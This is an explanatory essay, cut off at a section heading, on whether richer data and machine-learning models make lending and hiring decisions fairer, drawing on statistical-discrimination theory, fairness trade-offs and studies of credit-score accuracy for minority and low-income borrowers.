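# Does richer data about people make automated decisions fairer or less fair?

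## The lending decision and three ways its data can get richer

Credit scoring uses records of past borrowing to predict whether a person will repay a new loan. American lenders have relied on it for decades, and employers, landlords and insurers now screen people with the same scores. Each of them wants to know something that nobody can observe yet, such as future repayment, and guesses at it from a signal, which is a fact already on record, such as a credit score. Some signals are noisier than others, meaning that they stray further from the truth, and the same signal can be precise for one group of people and noisy for another.

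Lenders can now add bank transactions, rent payments, schooling and phone use to an applicant's record and feed all of it to machine-learning models. People disagree about whether this makes lending decisions fairer, and both sides have reasonable arguments. A lender that knows little about an applicant treats her as an average member of a group that looks risky. Optimists argue that better data help lenders identify the reliable payers in that group. Pessimists argue that the same data expose riskier people who benefited from being treated as average, so lenders will refuse some of them and charge others more. They also worry that lenders might use seemingly unrelated facts to infer race or sex, which the law bars from the decision. Both effects come from the same change. When a lender learns to distinguish applicants it used to treat alike, it will judge some less risky and others more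 risky, and the technique alone doesn't determine in advance which groups will benefit.

### From the application to the price

Ana, an invented applicant, asks to borrow $1,000 for one year. Her application gives her identity, address and income. The lender's software then requests her credit report from one of the three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. According to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023), such a report covers her loans and cards, what she owes on them, how punctually she has paid, debts in collection, bankruptcies and recent applications for credit. It does not include her salary, savings, checking account or any payday loans.

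A scoring formula turns the report into a number. The two main American families of scores, FICO and VantageScore, estimate the chance that a person will default within the next 24 months. Default means failing to repay a loan as agreed, and scorers usually date it from when a borrower falls 90 days behind. The formula calculates the logarithm of the odds of default and converts it to a scale that typically runs from 300 to 850, so a fixed number of points multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If every extra 100 points cut the odds to a fifth (an invented figure), odds of 1 to 4 at a score of 600 would become 1 to 20 at 700 and 1 to 100 at 800. The default rates would be 20%, 4.8% and 1%, so losing 100 points would add about fifteen percentage points of risk for someone at 700 but under four for someone at 800.

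The lender may combine the score with Ana's income to predict her risk on this particular loan. Say the prediction is 5%. It compares that with its cutoff, the predicted risk above which it refuses. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study of underwriting models for the nonprofit FinRegLab, used cutoffs of 3% to stand for cautious mainstream lenders, 5% for lenders to slightly riskier customers and 7% for subprime lenders. Ana fails at the first of these lenders and passes at the other two. (Their models predicted default within 12 months, so a "5% risk" there and a "5% risk" behind a FICO score are different quantities.)

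Finally, the lender sets the price. Suppose the lender's money costs 4% a year and it recovers 40 cents on the dollar when a borrower defaults. It breaks even at the interest rate r that solves (1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.4p = 1.04, where p is the predicted chance of default. Ana's predicted chance of default is 5%, so her break-even rate is 7.4%. For someone with an 11% chance, it is 11.9%.

Two properties of the predictions matter throughout, ranking and calibration. AUC measures ranking as the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates, so that among people given a 5% risk, about five in a hundred default. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, halving every prediction of a well-calibrated model leaves its AUC unchanged,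 but the predicted risks are then half the actual default rates.

Credit scores are noisy on both counts, which Gibbs and colleagues attribute partly to mistakes in the files, identity theft, gaps in coverage, and delays in reporting. A score also cannot distinguish someone who fell behind after a mass layoff from someone who was careless. By law, the formulas must leave out protected characteristics, which are traits such as race and sex that a lender may not use in a decision, or may use only within limits.

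### Three changes that share a name

People use "richer data" to mean covering more people, collecting more variables about each person, or fitting a more flexible model to the variables already collected.

Coverage comes first because some applicants can't be scored at all. FICO requires at least one account reported in the past six months and one that is at least six months old. A newcomer fails that test, and so does a retiree who closed her last card years ago. Credit reports mainly record borrowing, so people need to borrow to build a credit history.

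The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending in the US, revised its count of these people in June 2025. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) estimate that 12.5% of adults, or about 32 million people, had no credit score in December 2020. About 7.0 million of them had no credit record, and about 25 million had a record that a commercial scoring model could not score.

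Many articles still repeat the bureau's older estimate that about 45 million people had no credit score in 2010, including 25.9 million with no credit record. The sample behind that estimate lacked every record that held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, so people with such records were counted as having none. The bureau also made a smaller error in the other direction by counting people as having a record when their file held only lenders' inquiries. Correcting both errors lowers the number without a record in 2010 to 13.5 million and raises the number with an unscored record to 29.7 million. The total without a score hardly changes, so the fall from about 43 million in 2010 to 32 million in 2020 is real.

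Even the corrected estimate of 7 million may be too low, because the bureau subtracts the number of credit records from the census population, and some of those records belong to people who have left the country. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) matched credit files to census records person by person and found a file for only 91% of people by age 30.

Sources also use the term "thin file" inconsistently. A thin file is a credit record with too few or too recent entries to support a reliable score. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) applies the term to all 25 million unscored records, but by the consumer bureau's breakdown, more than half of those are stale, with no recent activity. Zhao and Cochran quote an Equifax estimate of 62 million thin files, which includes anyone with two or fewer accounts, scored or not.

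Collecting more variables differs in that it can change the prediction for someone who already has a score. Alternative data are information used in lending that a traditional credit report does not contain. The Federal Reserve article separates financial kinds, chiefly cash-flow data (records of money entering and leaving a bank account), from non-financial kinds, such as a person's field of study or type of smartphone. It favours the financial kinds because an overdraft is plainly connected to repayment and a smartphone is not.

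A more flexible model uses the same facts about each person but can combine them in more ways. Logistic regression, the traditional method, adds up a separate contribution from each variable. A machine-learning model can learn that a high card balance is a bad sign in some credit histories and harmless in others.

Zhao and Cochran separated the effects of these last two changes by building models with and without cash-flow data, using each statistical method. Their starting point, logistic regression on credit-bureau data, had an AUC of 0.8653. Cash-flow data raised it by 0.0029, machine learning by 0.0178, and the two together by 0.0201. The new method raised the AUC about six times as much as the new variables did, at least for these borrowers. Everyone in the data had a bank account and a loan, and the analysis left out anyone without a credit score. Zhao and Cochran believe that cash-flow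 data would have helped more for people with little or no credit history, but they concede that they cannot establish this with their sample.

So a result about one change is poor evidence about another, but writers treat such results as interchangeable. The Federal Reserve article first defines "invisible primes" as borrowers with low scores and short credit histories who are unlikely to default, and later extends the term to low-risk people with no score. Bloom Credit's *The Invisible Prime Credit Borrowers*, a vendor's page, says that these borrowers lack scores. This makes a finding about people with low scores look like a finding about the 32 million people with none.

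Academic work sometimes contains the same mistake. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal*, compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Bakker and colleagues cite the result in a footnote as showing that more account information would widen the gap in scores between Black and White applicants, but the difference between the models was the statistical method. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, also tested a machine-learning model, comparing it with a widely used credit score, and reported better predictions for young, low-income and minority borrowers. That result is encouraging about modelling, but it isn't evidence about people who have no credit bureau record.

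### Four things "unfair" can mean

Critics who call a lending system unfair may mean that it approves one group less often than another, or that it wrongly refuses good payers more often in one group. They may also mean that it is miscalibrated for a group, whose members default more or less often than predicted, or that it charges different prices to people with the same risk. The same change in the data can improve one of these measures and worsen another, as an invented example shows.

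Two groups of 100 people apply to a lender whose cutoff is 12%. Members of group A have long credit records, so the lender can already tell steady earners from irregular ones. Members of group B have little credit history, so the lender assigns each of them the group's average risk. The lender then buys cash-flow data that separate steady from irregular earners in group B.

| Applicants | Number | Would default | Predicted risk before | Decision before | Predicted risk after | Decision after |
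|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, steady | 60 | 3 | 5% | accept | 5% | accept |
| Group A, irregular | 40 | 4 | 10% | accept | 10% | accept |
| Group B, steady | 60 | 3 | 11% | accept | 5% | accept |
| Group B, irregular | 40 | 8 | 11% | accept | 20% | refuse |

Before the purchase, the lender accepts everybody, so approval rates are equal and no good payer is turned away. But by the break-even formula above, the steady earners in group B pay 11.9%, while equally safe people in group A pay 7.4%. After the purchase both pay 7.4%, so prices at equal risk have become fair. However, the lender now approves 100% of group A but only 60% of group B, and it refuses 32 (36%) of the 89 people in group B who would have repaid. Calibration is perfect both before and after. A lender can be perfectly calibrated for a group while knowing only the group's average, which is a reason not to rely on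 calibration alone.

If the cutoff is 10% and everything else stays the same, the lender without cash-flow data refuses all of group B, at 11%, and accepts all of group A. With the data, it accepts 60 people from group B, at the same price as their counterparts in group A. Every measure that was unequal improves. The hopeful view is therefore correct about this lender and the gloomy view about the earlier one, even though both have the same applicants and buy the same data.

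Part of the tension is mathematical, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves. If a model is calibrated within a group, the predicted risks of the group's members add up to its number of defaulters. If b is the group's default rate, x is the average predicted risk of its repayers and y is that of its defaulters, then (1 − b)x + by = b, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b). For repayers to look equally safe in both groups, and defaulters equally risky, the left side must be the same for both. But the right side differs whenever their default rates differ. The only exception is a perfect model, with x = 0 and y = 1. In the table, after the new data arrive, repayers' average predicted risk is 6.9% in group A and 10.4% in group B.

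Real credit scores show the same conflict. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, against 47% of White people and 39% of Asian people. Judged by calibration, the scores were too high for Black borrowers. But among people with the same later repayment, Black borrowers still had lower scores, so by that measure their scores were too low.

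A lender's profit also depends on which standard it uses. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calculates the difference from FICO scores by race, under one set of assumptions about profits. A single cutoff that ignored race kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Cutoffs that gave good payers of every race the same chance of a loan kept 92.8%, and cutoffs that equalised approval rates across races kept 69.8%.

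All of this can happen without ill will. Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment by a decision-maker who has imperfect information about individuals and relies on group averages, or on signals that are less accurate for one group. A lender who discriminates from dislike, by contrast, turns away people it can see are good payers, losing profit and leaving an opening for rivals. Better data can reduce statistical discrimination but do little about dislike. Competition is a weaker remedy for statistical discrimination than for dislike. The 60 steady earners in group B paid 11.9% because the lender could not identify them from their records, and any other lender with the same records would have had to quote them the same rate.

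## How a noisy signal leads to unequal treatment

In the example above, the lender at first knew only group B's average risk. Decision-makers usually also have a score, a test result or an interview for each applicant, but it is noisier for some groups than for others. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, a 1972 article by the economist Edmund Phelps, modeled how a rational employer would use such signals. Aigner and Cain (1977) corrected and extended his model in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*. Both papers are about employers estimating workers' skill, but the arithmetic is the same for a lender estimating repayment.

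### The best guess

Call the thing the decision-maker wants to know the applicant's quality. In the model, quality follows a bell curve within each group, with mean m and variance V, which measures how widely people differ. The decision-maker sees a signal equal to the person's quality plus a random error. The errors also follow a bell curve, average out to zero and have variance N, the signal noise. The best estimate of someone's quality is then

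estimate = (1 − g) × m + g × signal, where g = V/(V + N).

The weight g lies between 0 and 1. If the signal has no noise, g is 1 and the decision-maker goes by the signal alone. As the noise grows, g falls towards 0 and every applicant's estimate moves towards the group mean. The decision-maker discounts the signal because an unusually high one is probably partly due to a lucky error.

Suppose two groups have the same mean and spread of quality, with m = 0 and V = 1. The signal has noise of 0.25 in the precise group, which makes g 0.8, and noise of 1 in the noisy group, which makes g 0.5. An applicant with a signal of 1.5 gets an estimate of 1.2 in the precise group but only 0.75 in the noisy one. With a signal of −1.5, she gets −1.2 in the precise group and −0.75 in the noisy one. So noise lowers the estimates of people who look strong and raises those of people who look weak. The noisy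 group's estimates are closer to its mean, with a standard deviation of 0.71, against 0.89 in the precise group and 1 for true quality.

However, estimates average 0 in both groups, so an employer who pays each worker her estimated quality pays both groups the same on average. Aigner and Cain therefore denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination, which for groups means average pay out of proportion to average productivity. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) distinguishes individual-level discrimination, which is different treatment of two people with the same signal, from group-level discrimination, which is different average pay for equally productive groups. Unequal noise always produces the first kind, but whether it also produces the second depends on how the decision-maker uses the estimates.

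The formula also requires the decision-maker to know how noisy each applicant's signal is. Suppose a lender ignores this and accepts anyone with a raw signal above 0.8. It accepts 28.6% of the noisy group and 23.7% of the precise group, because noise spreads the raw signals more widely. But applicants who only just pass have an average quality of 0.64 in the precise group and 0.40 in the noisy one, so the lender is wrong to treat them alike. A lender barred from considering race can still consider the length of a credit record, so it can often apply the discount without knowing anyone's group.

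### The effect reverses around the average

Suppose the lender uses the formula correctly and accepts everyone whose estimated quality exceeds a minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, it accepts 28.8% of the precise group and 24.0% of the noisy group. If it lowers the minimum to −0.5, it accepts 71.2% of the precise group and 76.0% of the noisy group. Although the two groups are equally good, the noisy group is accepted less often when the minimum is high and more often when it is low.

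The table also gives results for a group about which the lender has no signal and for one whose quality it sees perfectly. A decision is correct if the lender accepts someone whose true quality exceeds the requirement or refuses someone whose true quality does not.

| Signal noise (N) | Weight on the signal (g) | Accepted, requirement 0.5 | Accepted, requirement −0.5 | Correct decisions, either requirement |
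|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 0% | 100% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24.0% | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 28.8% | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 100% |

Better data therefore raise a group's approvals when the requirement is above the group's mean and lower them when it is below. Correct decisions increase in both cases. The switch happens exactly at the mean because the bell curve is symmetrical. Default risks are skewed, with many safe borrowers and a few very risky ones, so in lending the switch may happen somewhat away from the mean. The 10% and 12% cutoffs in the earlier example were on either side of that point.

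The share of correct decisions doesn't show who bears the mistakes. At the strict lender, 76% of qualified applicants in the precise group get a loan, against 54% in the noisy group. At the lenient lender, those figures are close, at 92% and 90%, but 46% of unqualified applicants in the noisy group get a loan, against 24% in the precise group. A lenient lender with no signal accepts everybody, including all qualified applicants. If it starts using a noisy signal, it refuses 10% of them, and it needs much better data to bring that figure back to zero. A small improvement in data can therefore hurt qualified applicants even where a large one would not.

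The stricter the requirement, the more noise matters. At a requirement of 1, the precise group passes 1.7 times as often as the noisy one, and at 2 it passes more than five times as often. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch based on this idea. When many candidates compete for a few jobs, the jobs go to those with the best estimates, who come disproportionately from the group that employers can judge well. As the number of candidates per job grows, the chance that this group takes every job approaches one. When the number of places is fixed, the reversal comes when half the candidates get in. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites earlier work showing that noisily measured candidates win less than their share when fewer than half get in.

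New data can narrow the gap even if they are equally precise for everyone. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) models employers who combine a subjective impression, noisier for minority applicants, with an objective signal that is equally precise for all. Adding an objective signal with noise of 0.25 to the example raises g from 0.8 to 0.89 in the precise group and from 0.5 to 0.83 in the noisy one, because the precisions of independent signals (the reciprocals of their noise) add up. At a requirement of 0.5, the gap in approvals falls from 4.8 percentage points to 0.6. But the gap would widen if the new data were precise only for people whom the lender could already judge well.

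### A group with a lower average

Now suppose the signal has noise of 1 in both groups, but one group has a mean of −0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because of worse schooling or lower wealth. An applicant with a signal of 1 then gets an estimate of 0.5 in the higher group and 0.25 in the lower one. Applicants with a *true quality* of 1 also get estimates that average 0.5 and 0.25, because the lender pulls each estimate towards the group's mean. With a requirement of 0.5, the lender accepts 54% of qualified applicants from the higher group and 33% from the lower one.

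Aigner and Cain did not count this as economic discrimination by the employer, who pays each group what it produces on average. They placed the injustice earlier, in unequal schooling and other disadvantages that people bring to the labour market. Yet they called the resulting inequality between equally able workers "profoundly disturbing", and took some comfort in expecting it to shrink as employers learn more about each worker.

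Hiding group membership from a model does not necessarily remove the problem. In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, Reich (2021) used people's assets, debts and income from a US Census survey to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The model did not include education, but among people who did pay, it was less likely at every cutoff to classify those with at most a high-school education as creditworthy. If income and debts account for the difference between the groups, the score pulls people towards their group's average, even though the lender doesn't know which group they belong to.

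Reich also proves that, to accept good payers from the lower group at least as often as good payers from the higher one, the lender must either let the lower group make up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people who would repay, or make more accurate decisions about its members. Traditional affirmative action increases the group's share. Reich instead recommends improving accuracy by collecting extra data about the disadvantaged group, an approach called "affirmative information".

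The numerical example shows why this can work. If the noise for the lower group falls from 1 to 0.25, the share of its qualified applicants who get a loan rises from 33% to 64%, which is more than in the higher group. The lender accepts 13.2% of the whole group instead of 7.9%, and makes fewer mistakes. The remedy depends on the requirement being well above the group's mean, which is more likely when that mean is low.

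### Why a well-measured group earns more on average

Noise leaves average pay unchanged if an employer only sets a wage for one job, but not if the employer can also choose which job to give each worker. Suppose output equals quality in a demanding job and is −0.5 on the same scale for everybody in a routine job. The employer gives each worker the job in which she is expected to produce more and pays her the expected output. Average pay is then 0.161 in the precise group and 0.100 in the noisy one. The precise group earns more even though fewer of its workers get the demanding job (71.2% against 76.0%), because the employer can better identify the people who would probably do badly in that job and give them routine work instead.

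The statistician David Blackwell proved a general form of this result in the early 1950s. One signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second. In the example, adding noise of 0.75 to the precise group's signal gives a signal just like the noisy group's. An employer with the better signal could add that noise and make the same choices as with the worse one, so the better signal cannot lower expected output.

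*Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2022) restates Blackwell's theorem in terms of pay. Suppose two populations have the same skills, employers have accurate beliefs about them, and competition makes employers pay workers what they are expected to produce. If population I's signals are more informative than population J's, every employer pays I at least as much as J on average. Otherwise, some possible employer pays I less on average.

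Often neither group's signals are more informative than the other's. *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) gives an example with three equally common types of worker. In population A, employers can identify type 1 but cannot tell types 2 and 3 apart. In population B, they can identify type 3 but cannot tell types 1 and 2 apart. One task yields 1 from a type 1 worker and nothing from the others, and another yields 0.5 from type 2, 3 from type 3 and nothing from type 1. An employer with both tasks pays population A 1.5 on average and population B 1.33. A different employer, with one task that yields 1 from types 1 and 2 only and another that yields 1 from type 3 only, pays population A 0.67 and population B 1. Which group has the better data can therefore depend on the decision the data are for.

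Chambers and Echenique show that unequal pay is impossible only if each distribution of skills could have come from just one distribution of signals. Escudé and colleagues conclude from this that whenever two equally skilled populations differ at all in their signals, some possible employer would pay them differently.

The theorem is less reassuring for borrowers than for workers. A worker who loses the demanding job still has the routine one, and the model assumes that workers receive the full value of better sorting because employers compete for them. A refused borrower may have no alternative, and better sorting benefits borrowers as a group only if lenders pass the savings on through lower rates.

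Escudé and colleagues also consider employers who must pay to see the signal, for example by interviewing. Suppose the employer hires anyone whose estimated skill is above zero and keeps the output. Before subtracting its cost, an interview is worth 0.357 on average for a candidate from the precise group and 0.282 for one from the noisy group. If an interview costs 0.3, the employer interviews everyone in the precise group and nobody in the noisy one, though the groups are equally skilled.

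Differences in noise are usually explained by language barriers and tests designed with one group in mind, but employers may also cause some of the difference because examining candidates takes effort. Echenique and Li (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, model an employer who chooses how closely to examine each candidate and may find it most profitable to examine some groups less closely. They also describe a model by Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues in which employers who pick out a few top candidates examine minority applicants too little, while employers who reject only the worst examine them too much. Both errors hurt minority applicants.

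### When beliefs about a group are wrong

All of this assumes that the employer knows each group's true mean. If the employer has the wrong mean, the error enters its estimate with weight 1 − g. Suppose an employer thinks a group's mean is −0.5 when it is 0. It then underpays the group by 0.25 on average if g is 0.5, but by 0.10 if g is 0.8. Better data reduce the effect of a false belief because the employer relies on the belief less. If the employer instead overestimates the mean by 0.5, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the group's average pay by cutting its overpayment from 0.25 to 0.10.

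Accurate information about individuals can therefore lower a group's average pay. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of extra information into two parts. Better matching of workers to tasks never lowers pay, but correcting false beliefs can raise or lower it. In the paper's example, a low-skilled worker produces 0.25 on a safe task and 0 on a demanding one, while a high-skilled worker produces 0.75 and 1. Employers start with no information about individuals, then learn everyone's skill. The table gives average pay for an underrated group and an overrated one.

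| | Share believed highly skilled | True share | Pay with no information | Effect of correcting beliefs | Effect of better matching | Pay with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrated group | 25% | 75% | 0.375 | +0.250 | +0.1875 | 0.8125 |
| Overrated group | 75% | 25% | 0.750 | −0.500 | +0.1875 | 0.4375 |

Both effects raise an underrated group's pay if skilled workers are better at every task and good signals are more common among them. An overrated group's pay can rise or fall because the two effects work in opposite directions.

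More information about people can widen a gap based on false beliefs. Escudé and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks if the information becomes nearly perfect. They prove that it also shrinks, under the same conditions on tasks and signals, if one group is overrated, the other is underrated, and the improvement is too small to change anyone's task. Otherwise the gap can widen. In one of their examples, half of each group is highly skilled, but employers believe the share is 75% in one group and 25% in the other. Workers can do a safe task, or a risky one that yields 4 from the skilled and loses 4 with the unskilled. The gap in average pay is 1.75 when the signal is pure guesswork. It falls to 1.49 when the signal is right 69% of the time, rises to 1.58 at 80%, and disappears at 100%. Between 69% and 80%, employers already sort the overrated group between the two tasks, and the members who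 seem most skilled earn more as the signal improves. Employers still give no one from the underrated group the risky task.

How much this matters depends on whether false beliefs survive. Aigner and Cain thought they would not, since an employer who misjudges workers loses money to rivals who judge them better. They found an explanation based on mistakes "even harder to accept" than one based on dislike, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction for the money lost. But in a footnote they allowed an exception if all current and potential employers make the same mistake, and people do share stereotypes. Onuchic describes a theory by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues in which people exaggerate whatever is more common in one group than in another. If 10% of one group and 5% of another default, people come to see default as typical of the first group because it is twice as common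 there, although 90% of that group repay. Competition would do little to correct a mistake that everyone is prone to make.

The evidence on whether people's beliefs about groups are accurate is mixed. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg ran an experiment on a website where users rate each other's posts, using accounts that differed in gender and past ratings. Users rated posts from new accounts lower if the account appeared to belong to a woman, but when accounts had a run of good ratings, they rated the women's posts higher. We would expect this reversal if some users underrate women and others know it, and so find a woman's good record more impressive.

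Lang and Lehmann (2012), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, describe an experiment by John List at a sports-card show. Sellers' opening prices were about 30% higher for women, non-white and older buyers than for young white men. When List asked dealers to match each group to the range of prices its members would pay, they were generally right, and experienced dealers did better. That supports Aigner and Cain's view that people learn to judge groups accurately, at least in a market where they trade often and soon see the results.

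### How much the theory explains

Aigner and Cain did not think that statistical theories explained most discrimination in the labour market. They had suggested that noise could lower a group's average pay if employers dislike risk. After an employer has seen the signal, the remaining variance in quality is V(1 − g), which is 0.2 in the precise group and 0.5 in the noisy one, so a risk-averse employer would pay the noisy group less. But large firms can spread that risk over many workers, and the employers least averse to risk would bid wages up. A large discount would also make it profitable to develop better tests for the group. Pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30% between Black and white workers with the same schooling seemed too big for risk aversion to explain. The model also implies that Black workers with poor signals should earn more than white workers with the same signals, and Aigner and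 Cain knew of no data that showed this.

Later theorists answered part of this by finding ways for unequal noise to lower average pay without any dislike of risk. Scarce jobs and the matching of workers to tasks both do so. Another way, in a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, is that people invest less in skills that employers will not notice. (Responses like this can also turn precision into a drawback, as *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) argues for applicants who spend effort on looking good.)

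Whether employers judge Black workers less accurately is harder to establish. Lang and Lehmann review several studies that use the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which a national survey gave to young people whether or not they were interested in the military. Employers did not see the scores. If employers judge a group inaccurately at first, its members' test scores should have little effect on their starting pay and more effect as employers get to know them. Joshua Pinkston found this pattern for Black men but not for white men. Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo found no racial difference in what employers knew at the start or in how fast they learned. Lang and Manove found that scores affected earnings similarly for Black and white men who had finished high school, but that higher scores did not raise the earnings of Black dropouts. All these studies assume that the test predicts productivity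 equally well for both groups, an assumption that is in doubt for most other signals.

Lang and Lehmann conclude that models of unequal noise can account for the pattern and size of racial wage gaps but do not address unemployment. Unemployment is especially hard to explain by noise alone because the effect of noise reverses around the mean. In 2008 the unemployment rate was 4.5% for white men aged 25 to 54 and 9.1% for Black men. A single hiring requirement that screened out 4.5% of the precise group in the example would lie far below the mean and screen out only 1.6% of the noisy group. The theory would then predict lower unemployment for the group with the worse signals. To predict higher unemployment for that group, it needs another factor, such as competition for scarce jobs, a lower group mean or prejudice.

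The wage data have also changed since Aigner and Cain wrote. They relied on evidence that Black workers fell further behind white workers as schooling increased, which is the expected pattern if schooling is the signal and is noisier for Black workers. Lang and Lehmann report that in later data the gap among men shrinks with education and may vanish among college graduates. Noise can still be part of the explanation if education makes people easier to judge. Arcidiacono and his co-authors found that the starting pay of both Black and white college graduates already reflected the ability that the test measures. Among high-school graduates, the scores had almost no effect on pay at first, but the effect grew steadily as workers gained experience.

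## How much worse credit scores work for people with thin records

Wage studies have struggled to show that a signal is noisier for one group than another, because employers rarely record how productive each worker turned out to be. Lending is easier to study because credit bureaus record who fell behind. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how well credit scores predict default for different groups of American mortgage applicants, then estimated how many more people lenders would approve if the scores were equally precise for everyone.

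They took the credit records of 50 million people for 2009 to 2017 and linked them to property deeds, mortgage lenders and a marketing database of names and addresses. They classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income. Credit records do not include race, so they inferred from each person's name and neighbourhood whether she probably belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and combined all minorities into one group.

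### Default among people who never got the mortgage

Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at other debts. They counted applicants as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within 24 months of applying. This works for most refused applicants, since 91% of them had some loan or card. Blattner and Nelson classed people as refused if their records showed an inquiry from a mortgage lender but no new mortgage in the next three quarters, so the group probably includes some who changed their minds.

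Blattner and Nelson checked whether falling 90 days behind on other debts is a good stand-in for mortgage default, using approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they could see. Of those who fell 90 days behind on other debts, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, against 4% of the rest. But 65% of the people who fell behind on the mortgage were not 90 days behind on other debts. They call the two kinds of default highly correlated, which seems to overstate the link. Still, lateness on other debts is a fair test of the credit score, which is meant to predict serious lateness on any account.

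VantageScore 3.0, the credit score tested, had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower. For low-income applicants it was 0.787, 9% below the 0.868 for everyone else. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so these percentages understate the difference. The score's improvement over guessing was 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income ones.

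Blattner and Nelson also matched approved borrowers to federal mortgage records, which include borrowers' self-reported race. The gap among these borrowers was smaller, at 0.789 against 0.764. They had expected this because the score's accuracy tends to differ less between groups among approved applicants. Studies that leave out refused applicants are therefore likely to understate the problem.

### Poor models or poor data

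A score can be less accurate for a group because the model is poor or because the data are poor. Suppose a high card balance is a warning sign in one group and harmless in another. A single formula fitted to both would score the smaller group less accurately, and a separate formula for each would fix that. But if two applicants each have one card opened last year, their records look the same, and no formula can predict which will repay. Blattner and Nelson called these problems "modeling bias" and "data bias" in an earlier draft. They later added a third, "irreducible error", for defaults that even ideal data could not predict.

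To test for poor models, they built their own on the records of about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables. They fitted one model to everyone, then a separate model to each group, and then a single model that gave both groups equal weight. The table shows the results for their most accurate method, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. (VantageScore's AUC is a little lower here than in the full data.)

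| | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| Separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Training a separate model for each group or weighting the groups equally made almost no difference. For low-income applicants, separate models narrowed the gap only from 0.077 to 0.074. One possible reason is that a flexible model already distinguished the groups using other data. But a simple logistic regression, which is worse at that, also gained almost nothing from being split. Blattner and Nelson conclude that the same facts predict default in much the same way in both groups, so the law against using race in a score reduces accuracy only slightly.

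Albanesi and Vamossy found that machine learning improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, which they present as contrary to the finding above. Their model had an average AUC of about 0.91, against 0.85 for the credit score. The length of a person's credit history accounted for 8% of the variation in the model's rankings, compared with 15% in the score's. The model's lower reliance on this factor helps young people, who have short histories.

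However, Blattner and Nelson's table contains a similar result. Replacing VantageScore with XGBoost raised the AUC by 0.066 for minority applicants and by 0.058 for others. XGBoost ranked minority applicants better than VantageScore ranked everyone else. So a better model helps disadvantaged borrowers slightly more than it helps others, but it closes only about a seventh of the gap in AUC between the groups. The two papers differ mainly in whether they judge a model by its accuracy for a disadvantaged group or by the difference that remains between groups.

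Blattner and Nelson also found that the score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people who had never missed a payment and 0.72 for people who had once fallen 90 days behind. They sorted applicants into nine kinds of record by thickness, past lateness and whether the person had a mortgage, then estimated how much the score's accuracy would still differ between groups if it were equally accurate for both groups within each kind. Differences in the mix of records accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. These shares are approximate, because the AUC of a whole group is not an average of the AUCs of its parts.

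In this calculation, a "thin" record is one with fewer than nine accounts ever or less than ten years of history, so the category includes many people with ordinary scores. Thin records without a late payment were about equally common among minority applicants (14%) and others (15%). But 24% of minority applicants had a thin record that included a serious default, compared with 11% of others, and the score was least accurate for people with such records.

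The rest of the gap came mainly from people with no late payments, meaning the score was worse at predicting a minority applicant's first default. Among people with thin records, the AUC was 0.075 lower for minority applicants in the group with no late payments and about 0.025 lower in the group with a past default.

Blattner and Nelson tested one explanation, that minority and low-income people borrow more from payday lenders, whose loans do not appear in ordinary credit reports. Adding payday records did not narrow the gap. They could not rule out that other data, such as bank transactions, would do so. Their preferred explanation is that the incomes of these groups are more volatile, which makes default harder to foresee, but their evidence for it is only suggestive. Bakker and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. They found that people's incomes, including how much they fluctuated,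 explained at most 19% of the gaps in serious delinquency between groups. (That is a finding about how often people fall behind, though, and not about how predictable it is.)

### What bank examinations reveal

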